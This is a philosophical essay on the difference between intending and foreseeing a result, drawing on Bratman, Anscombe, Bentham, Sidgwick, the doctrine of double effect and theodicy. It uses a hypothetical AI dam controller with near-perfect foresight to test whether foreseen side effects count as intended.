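# Does foreseeing every consequence of a plan mean intending all of them? Intention, foresight and highly predictive AI

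## What is the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it?

An agent foresees a result if it expects its action to bring that result about. Whether it also intends the result is an old question. On one view, an agent intends only the results it acts in order to bring about. On this view, a woman who takes the motorway to save time foresees that she will burn more petrol but does not intend to. On the other view, held by the English utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, foreseeing a result as certain or probable is enough for intending it. Moral theologians and lawyers have cared about the answer because they often judge an intended harm more harshly than one the agent merely foresaw. Lately the question has also been asked about artificial intelligence. If an AI system could predict nearly everything its plans would cause, then on Bentham and Sidgwick's view it would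 intend nearly all of it.

An *end* is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake. A *means* is an outcome the agent brings about because it helps to produce an end. A *side effect* is any other result of the action, however clearly the agent foresees it. Foresight can range from a faint suspicion to certainty.

### Two bombers

The standard illustration comes from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), by the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Two pilots want to help win a war against a country called Enemy, and both plan to weaken it by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrorize the population and so weaken Enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and he knows that his bombs will also destroy a school next to it and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a good deal and has concluded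 that the military gain outweighs the deaths (Information Philosopher's web page *Double Effect* reprints the passage).

Both men have the same end, victory, but only Terror Bomber uses the children's deaths as a means to it. Strategic Bomber's means is the destruction of the plant, and the deaths are a side effect. His plan would still explain how the bombs weaken Enemy if every mention of the children were removed, whereas Terror Bomber's plan would be missing a step. Both men foresee the deaths equally well, so if foresight were enough for intention, both would intend them. On what Bratman calls the commonsense view, which he states with some caution ("it seems"), only Terror Bomber does.

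Dumitrescu's *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions* challenges the claim that someone who bombs a munitions factory, knowing for certain that civilians will die, merely foresees their deaths. Cases with this kind of certainty are the ones at issue here.

Di Nucci objects instead, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, that the story leaves the two men's psychologies too vague. If they share the same beliefs about what weakens an enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children at all, and that unwarranted choice may explain why we judge him more harshly, without appeal to the distinction between means and side effects. If their beliefs differ, the two cases differ in more than what each man intends. This objection bears more on the moral lesson people draw from the bombers than on Bratman's description of their plans. Still, it is a good reason to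 prefer an example with one agent and one set of beliefs, in which only the probability of the harm changes.

### Three things that go by the name of intention

Part of the difficulty is that we use the word "intention" in more than one way. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Anscombe (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates all three with the writing of the entry. Its author intends to finish it by the end of the month, is typing the words intentionally, and is typing them with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence.

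In easy cases the three go together. Holton's *Anscombe II*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes Anscombe's example of a person who goes upstairs for a camera. If asked why she is climbing the stairs, she may state a plan (she is going to get the camera), describe what she is already doing (she is getting it) or give a purpose (she is climbing in order to get it). Any of these would answer the question. The three are still different things, and two examples from an earlier paper by Bratman show when they do not go together.

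In the first, from *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. Both games are hard, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He also knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he can hit at most one. Trying for both is still sensible, because it raises his chance of hitting one and winning a reward. Suppose he hits the first target by skill, in just the way he was trying to. Surely he hits it intentionally. But if that required an intention to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying for each in the same way. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which is irrational, yet nothing about his strategy is irrational. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without intending to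 do it.

The other example is closer to the bombers. A man intends to run a marathon and believes that running it will wear down his sneakers. He does not intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that he doesn't think about how to do it. By contrast, if he intends to reach the track by nine, he works out how to get there. If the sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices as he runs that he is wearing them down, Bratman thinks we would say he wears them down intentionally, though what he intends has not changed. Bratman adds in a footnote that he is not claiming the man runs the race *with the intention of* wearing down his sneakers.

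Philosophers who agree about an agent's purpose can still disagree about whether he acted intentionally. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knows that the water will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that, he was only doing his job. She defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. His reply is not among the answers her definition allows, so by that definition he does not poison them intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a version of the same case, says that a man who goes on pumping for his pay after he learns of the poison does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Neither usage implies that he pumps in order to poison anyone.

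The dispute over foresight concerns that last point, the intention with which an agent acts, and whether it includes a result merely because the agent foresees it. Someone who says that Strategic Bomber "intentionally" kills the children may mean only that he kills them knowingly and should answer for it. A philosopher who denies that he intends their deaths can often agree with that.

Anscombe also gives a rough check on what someone is acting for. If a person does one thing to make another happen, he cannot calmly accept the news that the second will not happen if he does the first. A poisoner who learns that his pumping will hurt nobody can no longer be pumping in order to kill, while a man who is just doing his job can hear the same news and carry on. A man's own word about his intentions is not final, however, and Anscombe asks whether he can settle what they are just by stating them.

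### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known use of the distinction is the doctrine of double effect, a principle of Catholic moral theology. It holds that a harm which it would be wrong to cause as a means may sometimes be permissible as a side effect. In 1949 the Jesuit theologian Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, set out its four conditions in a form that philosophers still cite. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if:

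1. the action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent;
2. he intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about;
4. he has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Terror Bomber fails the second and third conditions. Strategic Bomber, on the commonsense description, meets both, so if bombing a munitions plant is acceptable in itself, whether he may do it depends on the fourth. The second and third conditions are distinct, because the second concerns what the agent intends and the third concerns whether the harm brings about the good effect. A bomber who chose the munitions plant partly to kill the children next door, out of hatred, would fail the second condition but still meet the third.

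Mangan finds the first definite statement of the principle in the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he intends only to save his own life. Mangan admits that this reading is contested. Vicente Alonso, in a 1937 dissertation, read Aquinas as forbidding killing only as an ultimate end, which would let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means. Mangan replies that Aquinas uses "intend" for means as well as ends. Whoever is right about Aquinas, the modern doctrine needs this wider sense, because a principle that let people intend harm as a means would give no grounds for objecting to Terror Bomber.

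None of the four conditions mentions probability. In Mangan's oldest example, from the First Book of Maccabees, Eleazar stabs a war elephant from underneath because he believes it is carrying the enemy king, though he foresees that he will be killed when it falls. Mangan considers this justifiable under the principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the contrast between the two bombers also holds even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians.

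Certainty does matter in the doctrine, under the fourth condition, proportionality. The same entry cites Peter Cataldo's list of five factors to weigh in judging proportionality, which includes how certain the bad effect is to occur. A defender of double effect can therefore say that an act certain to cause a death needs a stronger justification than one that carries a remote risk of death, without saying that the agent intends the death.

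One can also accept the distinction but reject the doctrine. Bratman says that his interest is in the psychology, and that one can recognize a difference between intending a means and expecting a side effect without supposing that the difference has so much moral importance.

### The dam

The bombers are human beings with regrets and loyalties, and it is hard to keep these from colouring one's verdict. A simpler agent makes the question easier to isolate. Decision theorists often work with an idealized one, the expected-utility maximizer. It gives each possible outcome a number, the outcome's utility, which measures how good that outcome is by the agent's own standards. For each action open to it, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

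EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an action and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The agent takes the action with the highest total. If a bet gains 10 units of utility with probability one half and otherwise loses 2, the agent values it at 4 and prefers it to a certain gain of 3. Every outcome enters the sum in the same way, and nothing in the sum marks an outcome as a means or a side effect.

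An AI controller that runs a hydroelectric dam might choose by this rule. It opens a gate to send water through the turbines and generate power, and it predicts that the released water will flood homes downstream. Power is the controller's end, and the flow through the turbines is its means. The flood is a side effect, because it happens after the water has passed through the turbines and adds nothing to the output, and the controller counts flooded homes against a plan. A different controller might open the same gate to flood the homes, because its operators want the residents gone. This second controller is the counterpart of Terror Bomber, and both views agree that it intends the flood.

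The first controller is the harder case. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to a flood if it opens the gate, then opens the gate, and the flood happens. Now suppose it instead assigns a probability of 1 to a flood of exactly the same size. The controller places the same values on power and on flooded homes, the flood still contributes nothing to the power supply, and opening the gate still gets the highest score. (The last condition has to be stipulated because a more likely flood lowers that score, and if the score fell far enough, the controller would leave the gate shut.) If the controller did not intend the flood in the first case, does it intend the flood in the second?

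On Bentham and Sidgwick's definition, foreseeing the flood as probable means intending it, but someone who holds this definition must also say how high *p* must be for the flood to count as probable. What may be called a reasons account is any view on which an agent intends an outcome only if it acts in order to bring that outcome about, as an end or as a means. On such an account, foreseeing the flood doesn't mean intending it, whatever the value of *p*. A probability of exactly 1 is an idealization, so the practical case is near-perfect foresight, in which an agent correctly predicts, with probability close to 1, nearly everything a plan will cause.

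Whichever answer is right, certainty affects what an agent can rationally plan. Bratman argues that a rational agent's intentions should fit together into a plan that could succeed if its beliefs are true. With *p* at 0.1, the controller can open the gate and still plan to supply those same homes with electricity next week, but with *p* at 1 it has to plan around the flood. Agents plan around many things they don't intend, such as tomorrow's weather, so having to plan around the flood is far from enough to show that the controller intends it.

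Whether the controller intended a harm does not settle whether it, or the people who built it and run it, are to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that classing civilian deaths as unintended does not clear the people who caused them of moral responsibility. Its medical examples show that an intended harm can be permissible and an unintended one wrong. A surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life causes a serious injury as a means, and may be right to do so. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify it by saying that he only foresaw the death.

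## Why did Bentham and Sidgwick count foreseen results as intended?

Bentham and Sidgwick both thought a person should answer for harm he knowingly causes, whether or not he wanted it, and both chose to call such harm "intended". We can call this the *broad definition* of intention. Both knew that aiming at a result differs from expecting it, and Bentham supplied the terms many people still use to mark the difference.

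### Bentham's stag hunt

Bentham classifies intentional consequences in chapters VIII and IX of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the links in the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it was not one of those links. Bentham divides direct intention into two kinds. A consequence is *ultimately* intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough to move the person even if nothing further came of it. It is *mediately* intentional if it moved him only because he expected it to lead to something else. So an ultimately intentional consequence is an end, a mediately intentional one is a means, and an obliquely intentional one is a foreseen side effect.

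His example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow during a stag hunt. Bentham tells the story in several versions. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of destroying him, the death was ultimately intentional. If he did it to rob the body, it was mediately intentional. In another version, Tyrrel is aiming at a stag, sees the king riding the same way, and realizes he is as likely to kill one as the other. He does not want to kill the king, but he shoots anyway and kills him. Bentham calls this killing intentional, "but obliquely so".

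Tyrrel was far from certain in that version. Bentham applied "oblique intention" to any result that appeared likely, whereas lawyers now usually reserve it for results that a person foresaw as virtually certain.

In chapter IX, Bentham explains why the king's death can count as intentional even though Tyrrel was after the stag. He considers how Tyrrel could have meant to shoot in that direction without intending to kill the king, and every explanation he gives involves ignorance or a mistake. Tyrrel might not have known that the king was near, or might have thought that the arrow would not carry so far, or might have mistaken some bushes for a bank that would stop it. Without any such error, Bentham says, the intention extends from the act to its consequences. Tyrrel may not have positively wished for the king's death, but "in a certain sense he intended it".

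On this account, a person intends everything his action brings about except what he failed to see coming.

Bentham was writing about punishment, where it is useful to separate knowing harm from unknowing harm. Which offence a person committed can depend on whether he intended a consequence and whether he was aware of the circumstances, and the absence of either is usually a reason for leniency. Bentham guessed that Roman law would have classed oblique intention with deliberate wrongdoing, though it seemed to him to have hardly addressed the idea.

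Bentham also separated intention from motive. Suppose a man prosecutes you out of malice for a crime he wrongly believes you committed. His motive is bad, but Bentham is willing to call his intention good, because the consequences he expected, including the punishment of a criminal, would have been good. "Intention" here means roughly the set of consequences the agent thought he was bringing about, so it would be odd to leave out the ones he didn't want.

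John Austin, a follower of Bentham, took the idea into English legal theory in his lectures on jurisprudence, which began in 1828. In one of his examples, you shoot at a man, thinking it not unlikely that you will hit somebody standing next to him, and you kill the bystander. Austin holds that you intended the bystander's death, although you desired it neither as an end nor as a means. He does not add "obliquely", as Bentham would have.

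### Sidgwick's proposal

Sidgwick states the definition twice in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). In Book I he calls it "most convenient" to count as intended both the results an agent desired and those he foresaw as certain or probable but did not desire. In Book III he recommends the same usage "for purposes of exact moral or jural [legal] discussion".

Sidgwick's words "convenient" and, in Book III, "best" suggest that he is recommending a usage. He concedes that when we ordinarily speak of the intention of an act, we usually have desired consequences in view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) explains that he meant to lay out the methods of ethics he found implicit in common moral reasoning, so it is a little surprising that he knowingly departs from common speech here.

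Sidgwick does take a moral judgement from common opinion. He thinks everyone will admit that we cannot escape responsibility for the foreseen bad consequences of our acts by pleading that we did not desire them, either as ends or as means. If that plea fails, a moralist or a lawyer has little use for a word that separates the foreseen consequences we desired from those we did not. Sidgwick adds that these undesired results are "clearly chosen or willed by us", which is a separate argument about what a person decides on when he decides to act.

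Sidgwick's view of motives suggests another reason. He takes up Bentham's example of a malicious prosecutor and supposes that the man has a duty to prosecute. The man can refrain from insulting his enemy or taking unfair advantage of him. But if he feels both duty and malice, and both recommend exactly the same action, Sidgwick doubts that he can choose to act from only one of them, and is not conscious of any such power in himself. The man can still choose whether to prosecute, given what he expects to follow. Sidgwick concludes that judgements of right and wrong, strictly speaking, concern intentions and not motives. It would then make sense for "intention" to cover everything a person takes into account when choosing how to act.

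Sidgwick's own example gives little support to his broad definition of intention. He says that a man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive, but that we may judge his intention wrong. The false oath, however, is the man's means of saving his parent, so a reasons account also implies that he intends it. Sidgwick would need a case in which the bad result was a side effect.

The premise about responsibility also falls short of supporting the definition. The definition covers every foreseen consequence, but the premise is only about bad ones. A person may be unable to escape responsibility by pleading that he did not desire a bad consequence, yet the plea may still make some difference to how badly he behaved. In Book I Sidgwick even leaves open how far we are responsible for all the foreseen consequences of our acts. One can accept the premise and keep the ordinary meaning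 of "intend" by saying that people must answer for what they knowingly cause as well as for what they intend.

Ordinary language may accommodate both sides. *Intention and Agency*, a chapter on the legal concept, agrees with Bratman's view of the heirloom sneakers that we can say a person brings about an expected side effect intentionally without saying that he intends it. If this is how we talk, Sidgwick could have expressed his idea in ordinary words without stretching the meaning of "intend".

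### Anscombe's objection

The best-known attack on Sidgwick's definition is in Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She calls the definition "obviously incorrect" and doubts that anyone would now defend it, without arguing the point further. Her real target is the moral thesis that Sidgwick uses it to express. She restates this thesis in language she considers more accurate, as the claim that if a man can foresee an effect of his action, not intending it makes no difference to his responsibility for it.

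Anscombe tests Sidgwick's thesis on a man who is responsible for supporting a child. It would be bad of him to withdraw that support because he no longer wanted to give it. It would also be bad to withdraw it as a means of forcing someone else to do something, even something admirable. Suppose that he has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he could not support the child. Anscombe argues that, on Sidgwick's thesis, going to prison would make him just as responsible for the child's loss as if he had deliberately withdrawn his support. He therefore has to weigh the badness of abandoning the child against the badness of the disgraceful act. The disgraceful act may well be less vicious, in which case the comparison inclines him to do it.

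She thinks that once the man reasons this way, the only sensible thing for him to consider is what will happen, not the character of the act itself. He can then do something much worse than deliberately abandoning a child, if he judges that no great harm will come of it. *Modern Moral Philosophy* introduces the word "consequentialism" for the kind of moral philosophy that she thinks began with Sidgwick's move.

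The example has force, but some of that force comes from reading "cannot evade responsibility" as "is equally responsible", and Sidgwick wrote only the first. On almost any view, a man who goes to prison on principle ought to think about who will feed the child. Under the doctrine of double effect, he would also have to ask whether his reason for going was serious enough. Anscombe objects that the child's loss enters the man's deliberation at the same weight as desertion. Sidgwick's sentence about pleas does not commit him to that, though his utilitarianism may well do so. A utilitarian would reply that if the child's suffering really is worse than the disgraceful act, the man should do the disgraceful act, and that it isn't obvious why he should protect his own record at the child's expense.

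Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, finds in Anscombe's other writings a further reason for wanting the distinction. She believed that some acts, including murder, are wrong whatever the consequences. Cavanaugh illustrates this reason with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, he foresees that all twenty will die. If he were answerable for those deaths exactly as if he had intended them, he would be a murderer whether he accepted or refused, and he could not keep a rule against ever committing murder. With the distinction, he can keep the rule by refusing, because the deaths that follow are neither his end nor his means.

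Someone who believes in exceptionless prohibitions therefore needs to separate intended deaths from foreseen ones. Sidgwick didn't believe in such prohibitions, so this gives him no reason to change his mind. It also doesn't settle what "intend" means, because an absolutist could state the rule in Bentham's vocabulary, as a ban on directly intending the death of an innocent person, and it would apply to Jim in the same way.

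Anscombe also charges that Sidgwick's thesis makes excuses too easy. If the badness of an action depends on the consequences the agent expected, then a man who does something disgraceful can excuse the result by saying he didn't foresee it. In her view, a man is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad actions and gets no credit for the good ones, but he is not responsible for the bad consequences of good actions. Bentham partly answers the charge by distinguishing between failures of foresight. He calls an act heedless if a person of ordinary prudence and benevolence would have noticed the danger and taken care to avoid it, and rash if such a person would have seen through the mistaken belief that made the act look safe. But a man who calculates carefully and is unlucky is neither, so Bentham's categories would excuse him for the results of a bad action when Anscombe would not. The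 charge has little force against an agent with near-perfect foresight, which could hardly ever say that it didn't foresee a result.

### What defenders of Sidgwick can say

In *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, Cremaschi defends Sidgwick on two grounds, one of them historical. Anscombe presents Sidgwick's definition of intention as a turning point between the older utilitarians and the moral philosophers of her own century, and Cremaschi asks why she blames Sidgwick rather than Bentham. The question is fair, because Bentham had published the idea 85 years before *The Methods of Ethics*, and Austin had taught it to law students. The idea isn't especially utilitarian either, since someone with quite different views about right and wrong could hold that people answer for what they foresee. These points weaken Anscombe's history of ethics, but they don't show that the definition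 is a good one.

Cremaschi also argues from Sidgwick's revisions to the book. In the first edition, Sidgwick says that by an action he means the effects as the agent foresaw them. In the seventh, he says that the main prescriptions of duty concern *intentions* to produce external effects. Cremaschi suggests that Anscombe was working from an earlier edition and that her criticism does not fit the later position. This is hard to accept, because the seventh edition contains the sentence she objects to, in which intention includes every consequence foreseen as certain or probable. With "intention" defined that way, saying that duty concerns intentions does not distinguish aiming at a result from foreseeing it.

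A better defence is that Sidgwick was openly proposing a technical use of the word. When Anscombe calls his definition incorrect, she is in effect pointing out that people do not normally talk that way, which is no objection to such a proposal. She could still object that the proposal is a bad one because it makes an important difference harder to state. But Sidgwick still distinguishes results that the agent desired, for their own sake or as means, from those that merely accompany them, and he uses "motive" for foreseen results so far as the agent desires them. A philosopher can therefore separate Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber in Sidgwick's terms, by saying that only Terror Bomber desired the children's deaths as a means.

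Anscombe's later position also narrows the gap between her and Sidgwick. Cremaschi recounts that in the 1980s she put forward a "principle of side effects", which holds that where you may not aim at someone's death, you do not necessarily incur guilt by causing it. She said that other principles would have to decide when causing a death unintentionally was permissible. As early as 1961 she had attacked the idea that a person can make an act lawful by "directing his intention", which in practice meant making a little speech to himself about what he was really doing. Sidgwick was worried about much the same evasion. The two still disagree about whether some acts are ruled out before any weighing begins.

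### An agent that foresees everything

Bentham's rule was that a person intends whatever he brings about, less what he failed to foresee. Suppose now that an agent fails to foresee nothing. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of results that an action *a* will in fact cause, and let *t* be the probability at which a result counts as "probable". On the broad definition, the results that the agent brings about and intends are

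*I*(*a*) = { *o* in *C*(*a*) : P(*o* | *a*) ≥ *t* }

Ordinarily *I*(*a*) is much smaller than *C*(*a*), because we never think of most of what our actions cause. But an agent with perfect foresight gives every result in *C*(*a*) a probability of 1, so every result passes the threshold wherever *t* is set. *I*(*a*) is then the same set as *C*(*a*), and the agent counts as intending everything it causes. This removes one difficulty, since nobody has to say how probable a result must be to count as intended.

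If the marathon runner had this power, then by Sidgwick's definition he would intend to wear down his sneakers, slightly warm the air around him, startle a particular pigeon at the third mile, and leave a faint smell of sweat on a bus that evening. If a stranger saw him go by and decided to take up running, he would intend that too. Sidgwick's reason for the definition doesn't apply to most of these results. Nobody needs to stop the runner from evading responsibility for startling the pigeon, and if the stranger benefits, there is no bad consequence to answer for.

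If the broad definition were supposed to report what we ordinarily mean by "intend", Bratman's original runner, who has only ordinary foresight, would already be a counterexample. The perfect foreseer only adds more counterexamples of the same kind.

Bentham and Sidgwick have an easy answer to that, because neither claimed to be reporting ordinary usage. Bentham says "in a certain sense", and Sidgwick says "convenient". A word can also apply to everything in a group and still have meaning. "Mortal" applies to every human being, so it doesn't distinguish Socrates from Plato, but it is still true that Socrates was mortal. Similarly, it can be true in Bentham's sense that the perfect foreseer intends everything it causes. If we were then told that it intended a particular result, we would learn only that it caused the result, which we already knew, and nothing about why it acted.

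The broad definition was informative because people could fail to foresee the results of their acts. Saying that Tyrrel intended the king's death rules out the possibilities that he never saw the king or that he thought the arrow would fall short, both of which would matter to a court. As foresight improves, calling a result intended rules out less.

One of the two dam controllers opens the gate to generate power, and the other opens it to flood the homes. If both foresee the flood, then both intend it under the broad definition. Yet they would behave differently if engineers built a wall that protected the homes. The first would open the gate with fewer reservations, while the second would no longer have a reason to open it. Anyone managing the dam would therefore want to know which controller was installed.

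Bentham can distinguish the two controllers by saying that the first intends the flood obliquely and the second intends it directly. So the triviality objection does little to weaken his full scheme. It does count against using "intended" without the adverbs, as Austin did in his shooting example. When an agent foresees nearly everything, only these adverbs distinguish what it was after from what it merely foresaw, and the outcomes it directly intends are exactly those that a reasons account calls intended.

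### God as a perfect foreseer

In traditional theology, God created the world knowing everything that would happen in it, including every murder. By the broad definition, God therefore intends every murder. Most Christian writers have avoided this conclusion by appealing to something other than God's knowledge.

Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae*, holds that God neither wills evils to happen nor wills them not to happen. He wills to *permit* them, and the permitting is good. Aquinas thinks nobody wants an evil for itself. A person wills an evil only by wanting some good attached to it more than the good it takes away. God wills punishment in this way because he wills justice, and he wills that some things decay because he wills the order of nature. But God prefers no good to his own goodness, so he does not in any way will sin, which takes away a creature's right relation to that goodness.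 God foresees a plague and a murder equally well, so if Aquinas treats them differently, the difference must come from what God prefers.

As Cremaschi reads Aquinas, consequences that usually follow an act affect how good it is, whether the agent sought them or only foresaw them.

In the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, Calvin rejects the idea that God merely lets the wicked act and waits to see what they will do. Calvin argues that God permits something only because he wills it. His best example is the biblical story of Job, in which raiders steal Job's camels. God, Satan and the raiders are all at work in the theft, but God's purpose is to exercise Job's patience, Satan's is to drive him to despair, and the raiders want the camels. Calvin thinks this difference in purpose means God does not share the raiders' guilt.

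Calvin says that God wills everything God foresees, but he reasons in the opposite direction from Bentham. Calvin's God foresees events *because* he has decreed them, which doesn't support the claim that an agent who simply predicts a result thereby intends it. Calvin also still has to explain what God wills the theft for. The same question remains about any perfect foreseer once we have agreed to call everything it causes "intended".

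Heath White's *Fate and Free Will* (2019) is a recent defence of theological determinism, the view that God's will settles everything that happens. According to a *Religious Studies* review of the book, White considers this the most credible position on free will and divine power that a believer can take. He defines his determinism partly in terms of what God intends, but it does not require God to intend every event, though one would expect such a view to make God intend every evil.

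An agent's intentions can settle facts that the agent does not intend. When the dam controller decides to run the turbines at full flow, that decision and the shape of the valley together settle that the homes will flood, even though the controller may be acting only to generate power. The comparison is harder to maintain for God, because the controller has to take the valley as it is, while God is supposed to have made it. An all-powerful God could plead that an evil was a side effect only if the good he wanted could not possibly exist without that evil or something as bad.

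Leibniz tried to resolve this difficulty in his *Theodicy* (1710). He says that God surveys all the possible worlds and creates the best. He distinguishes God's *antecedent* will, which considers each good or evil by itself, from God's *consequent* will, which is the final decision after considering everything together. Antecedently, God wills every good and opposes every evil. These separate inclinations combine to produce the consequent will, much as the forces acting on a moving body combine to determine its path, and the result is a decision for the best world as a whole.

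Leibniz treats suffering and sin in that world differently. He says God often wills suffering as a punishment, or as a means to achieve a greater good or prevent a greater evil, but only permits sin, because sin is inseparable from the best world. He compares God to an officer guarding an important post in a time of danger. The officer learns that two soldiers in the town are about to kill each other, but he could stop them only by deserting his post. He stays, foreseeing the killing but not using it as a means to anything.

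The officer's case is clear because the quarrel contributes nothing to the defence of the post, but it is less clear that sin contributes nothing to the best world. If free creatures make the world best, and some of them will do wrong, their wrongdoing looks like a side effect of their freedom. But some Christians have thought the world better for containing forgiveness and redemption, and forgiveness requires something to forgive. On that view sin helps to produce the good for which God chose the world, so it begins to look like a means. God foresees the sin in both cases, so to tell them apart we would have to ask Bentham's question, whether the prospect of the sin was one of the links in the chain that led to the choice.

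Leibniz also insists that God chooses a world as a whole, not part by part. God makes a single decree, which brings the best world into existence with everything in it, and if the smallest evil were missing, it would be a different world. A critic can fairly ask how God could choose that whole world, knowing every part of it, without intending each part.

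## Does choosing a whole package mean intending every part of it?

The critic's question about Leibniz's God applies to anyone who makes a considered choice. Suppose a woman works out everything she expects an action to cause, good and bad, and then goes ahead. It seems natural to say that she has chosen all of it. If choosing something involves intending it, she also intends all of it, in the ordinary sense of the word. Sidgwick hinted at this reasoning when he said that we choose even the foreseen results we do not desire. This *package argument* is the strongest argument for the broad view, because most opponents of that view would accept its premises about deciding.

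### Ben and the gas

Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, tests the argument with the case of a man called Ben. A billionaire offers Ben three million dollars to pump poisonous gas into a house, payable only if the house fills with gas. Ben agrees and starts pumping, then discovers that a family is inside and realizes that they will die if he goes on. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he would lose the money if he stopped, so he reluctantly carries on and kills the family.

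The package argument then goes like this:

1. Ben knows that the family will die if he keeps pumping, and he seriously considers this before going on.
2. He decides to keep pumping.
3. *Holistic Decision*: if an agent seriously considers a known result of an action and decides on the action anyway, it decides on the result too.
4. So Ben decides to kill the family (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. *Decision-Intention*: if a rational agent decides to do something, it intends to do it.
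6. Ben is rational. He is greedy and callous, but he makes no mistake in his reasoning.
7. So Ben intends to kill the family (from 4, 5 and 6).

The argument is valid, and steps 1, 2 and 6 only describe the case, so the dispute is about Holistic Decision and Decision-Intention.

Peet thinks the conclusion is false as we would normally understand it. Ben is not looking for a way to make sure the family dies. If they ran out of the house, he would let them go and still do everything he had planned.

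Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the same material as a puzzle. The two premises and the claim that a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it are each plausible, but the three cannot all be true. Rozeboom would give up the claim about side effects only as a last resort, partly because people debating double effect take it for granted. That reason would not persuade a utilitarian like Sidgwick, who could say that the debate rests on a mistake.

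### Does Ben decide to kill the family?

Bratman accepts a version of Holistic Decision. In a passage Peet quotes, Bratman says it requires only "a certain clear-headedness and intellectual honesty". Once Ben has thought seriously about the deaths, he is choosing between two complicated situations, one with the money and the deaths and the other with neither. If he concludes only "I'll keep pumping", he is hiding part of his choice from himself.

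Bratman also warns against a way of deliberating he calls "Divide and Ignore", in which a person notices the drawbacks of an option but sets them aside and never considers them together. Suppose a new job is worth 10 to you, but its long commute, dull town and bad-tempered boss each subtract 4. If you compare the job's value with each drawback separately, the value is always greater, so you take the job. But the drawbacks add up to 12, so you should have turned it down.

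But Rozeboom points out that you can avoid this mistake without *deciding* on the drawbacks. You only need to form one belief about all of them and weigh the total against the job. Bratman's warning shows that you should consider the whole package when you choose, but not that you decide on all of it.

Rozeboom therefore offers a different argument, based on what decisions are for. We deliberate to settle what to do, so a decision that leaves us partly unsettled is defective. He imagines a father who can't both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but he finds the choice so uncomfortable that he never decides not to pick up his child, and treats that as something he merely predicts. He knows she will be left waiting, but he hasn't faced the question of whether to leave her there.

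According to Rozeboom, we stay undecided because we are not yet willing to accept the drawbacks of any of our options. To decide, we have to become willing, and believing that we will face a drawback doesn't make us willing to accept it. He supports this with the case of someone who discovers a serious drawback only after she has decided. The discovery may well make her unsure again. But discovering the drawback is just coming to believe in it, so if that belief were enough to reconcile her to it, the discovery could not have unsettled her. Rozeboom concludes that her decision has to include the drawback.

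Someone might object that other kinds of reasoning don't work like this. A detective can conclude that the butler did it without mentioning the evidence pointing to the cook. Rozeboom replies that the detective only has to overcome uncertainty, whereas a person deciding what to do usually has to overcome a reluctance to accept the drawbacks.

I think this is a good account of what is wrong with the father, but it raises a problem for the later steps of the package argument. Rozeboom describes the new attitude as a willingness "akin to consent", and says a person can have it towards a cost without being practically committed to bringing the cost about. If deciding on a cost involves only this willingness, then step 4 means that Ben has decided to put up with the family's deaths. But Decision-Intention is most plausible when "decides" has the stronger sense of resolving to do something. An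 argument that uses the weaker sense in step 4 and the stronger one in step 5 doesn't establish its conclusion.

A defender of the package argument could draw on Paul's *Deviant Formal Causation* (2011) to argue that Ben decides on the deaths in the stronger sense. Paul compares two versions of Anscombe's man at the pump, both of whom know about the poison. Murderous Gardener wants the people in the house dead, while Indifferent Gardener wants his wages. Paul doubts that Indifferent Gardener's practical reasoning includes only the steps from pumping to filling the cistern to earning his pay, with the poisoning confined to a separate prediction. His prediction that people will be poisoned is also a reason for him not to pump, and he decides to pump in light of it, even if he gives it little or no weight.

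Paul mentions, but does not adopt, the option of dropping the category of expected side effects and holding that everything foreseen is intended. She argues instead against views, inspired by Anscombe, on which an agent's knowledge of what he is doing makes his action the intentional action it is. She thinks these views have difficulty telling the gardeners' actions apart, because the gardeners know the same things. She prefers the theory that intentional actions are those with the right kind of psychological cause. Van Miltenburg replies in *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects* that a properly developed account of such knowledge of one's own action can avoid the difficulty.

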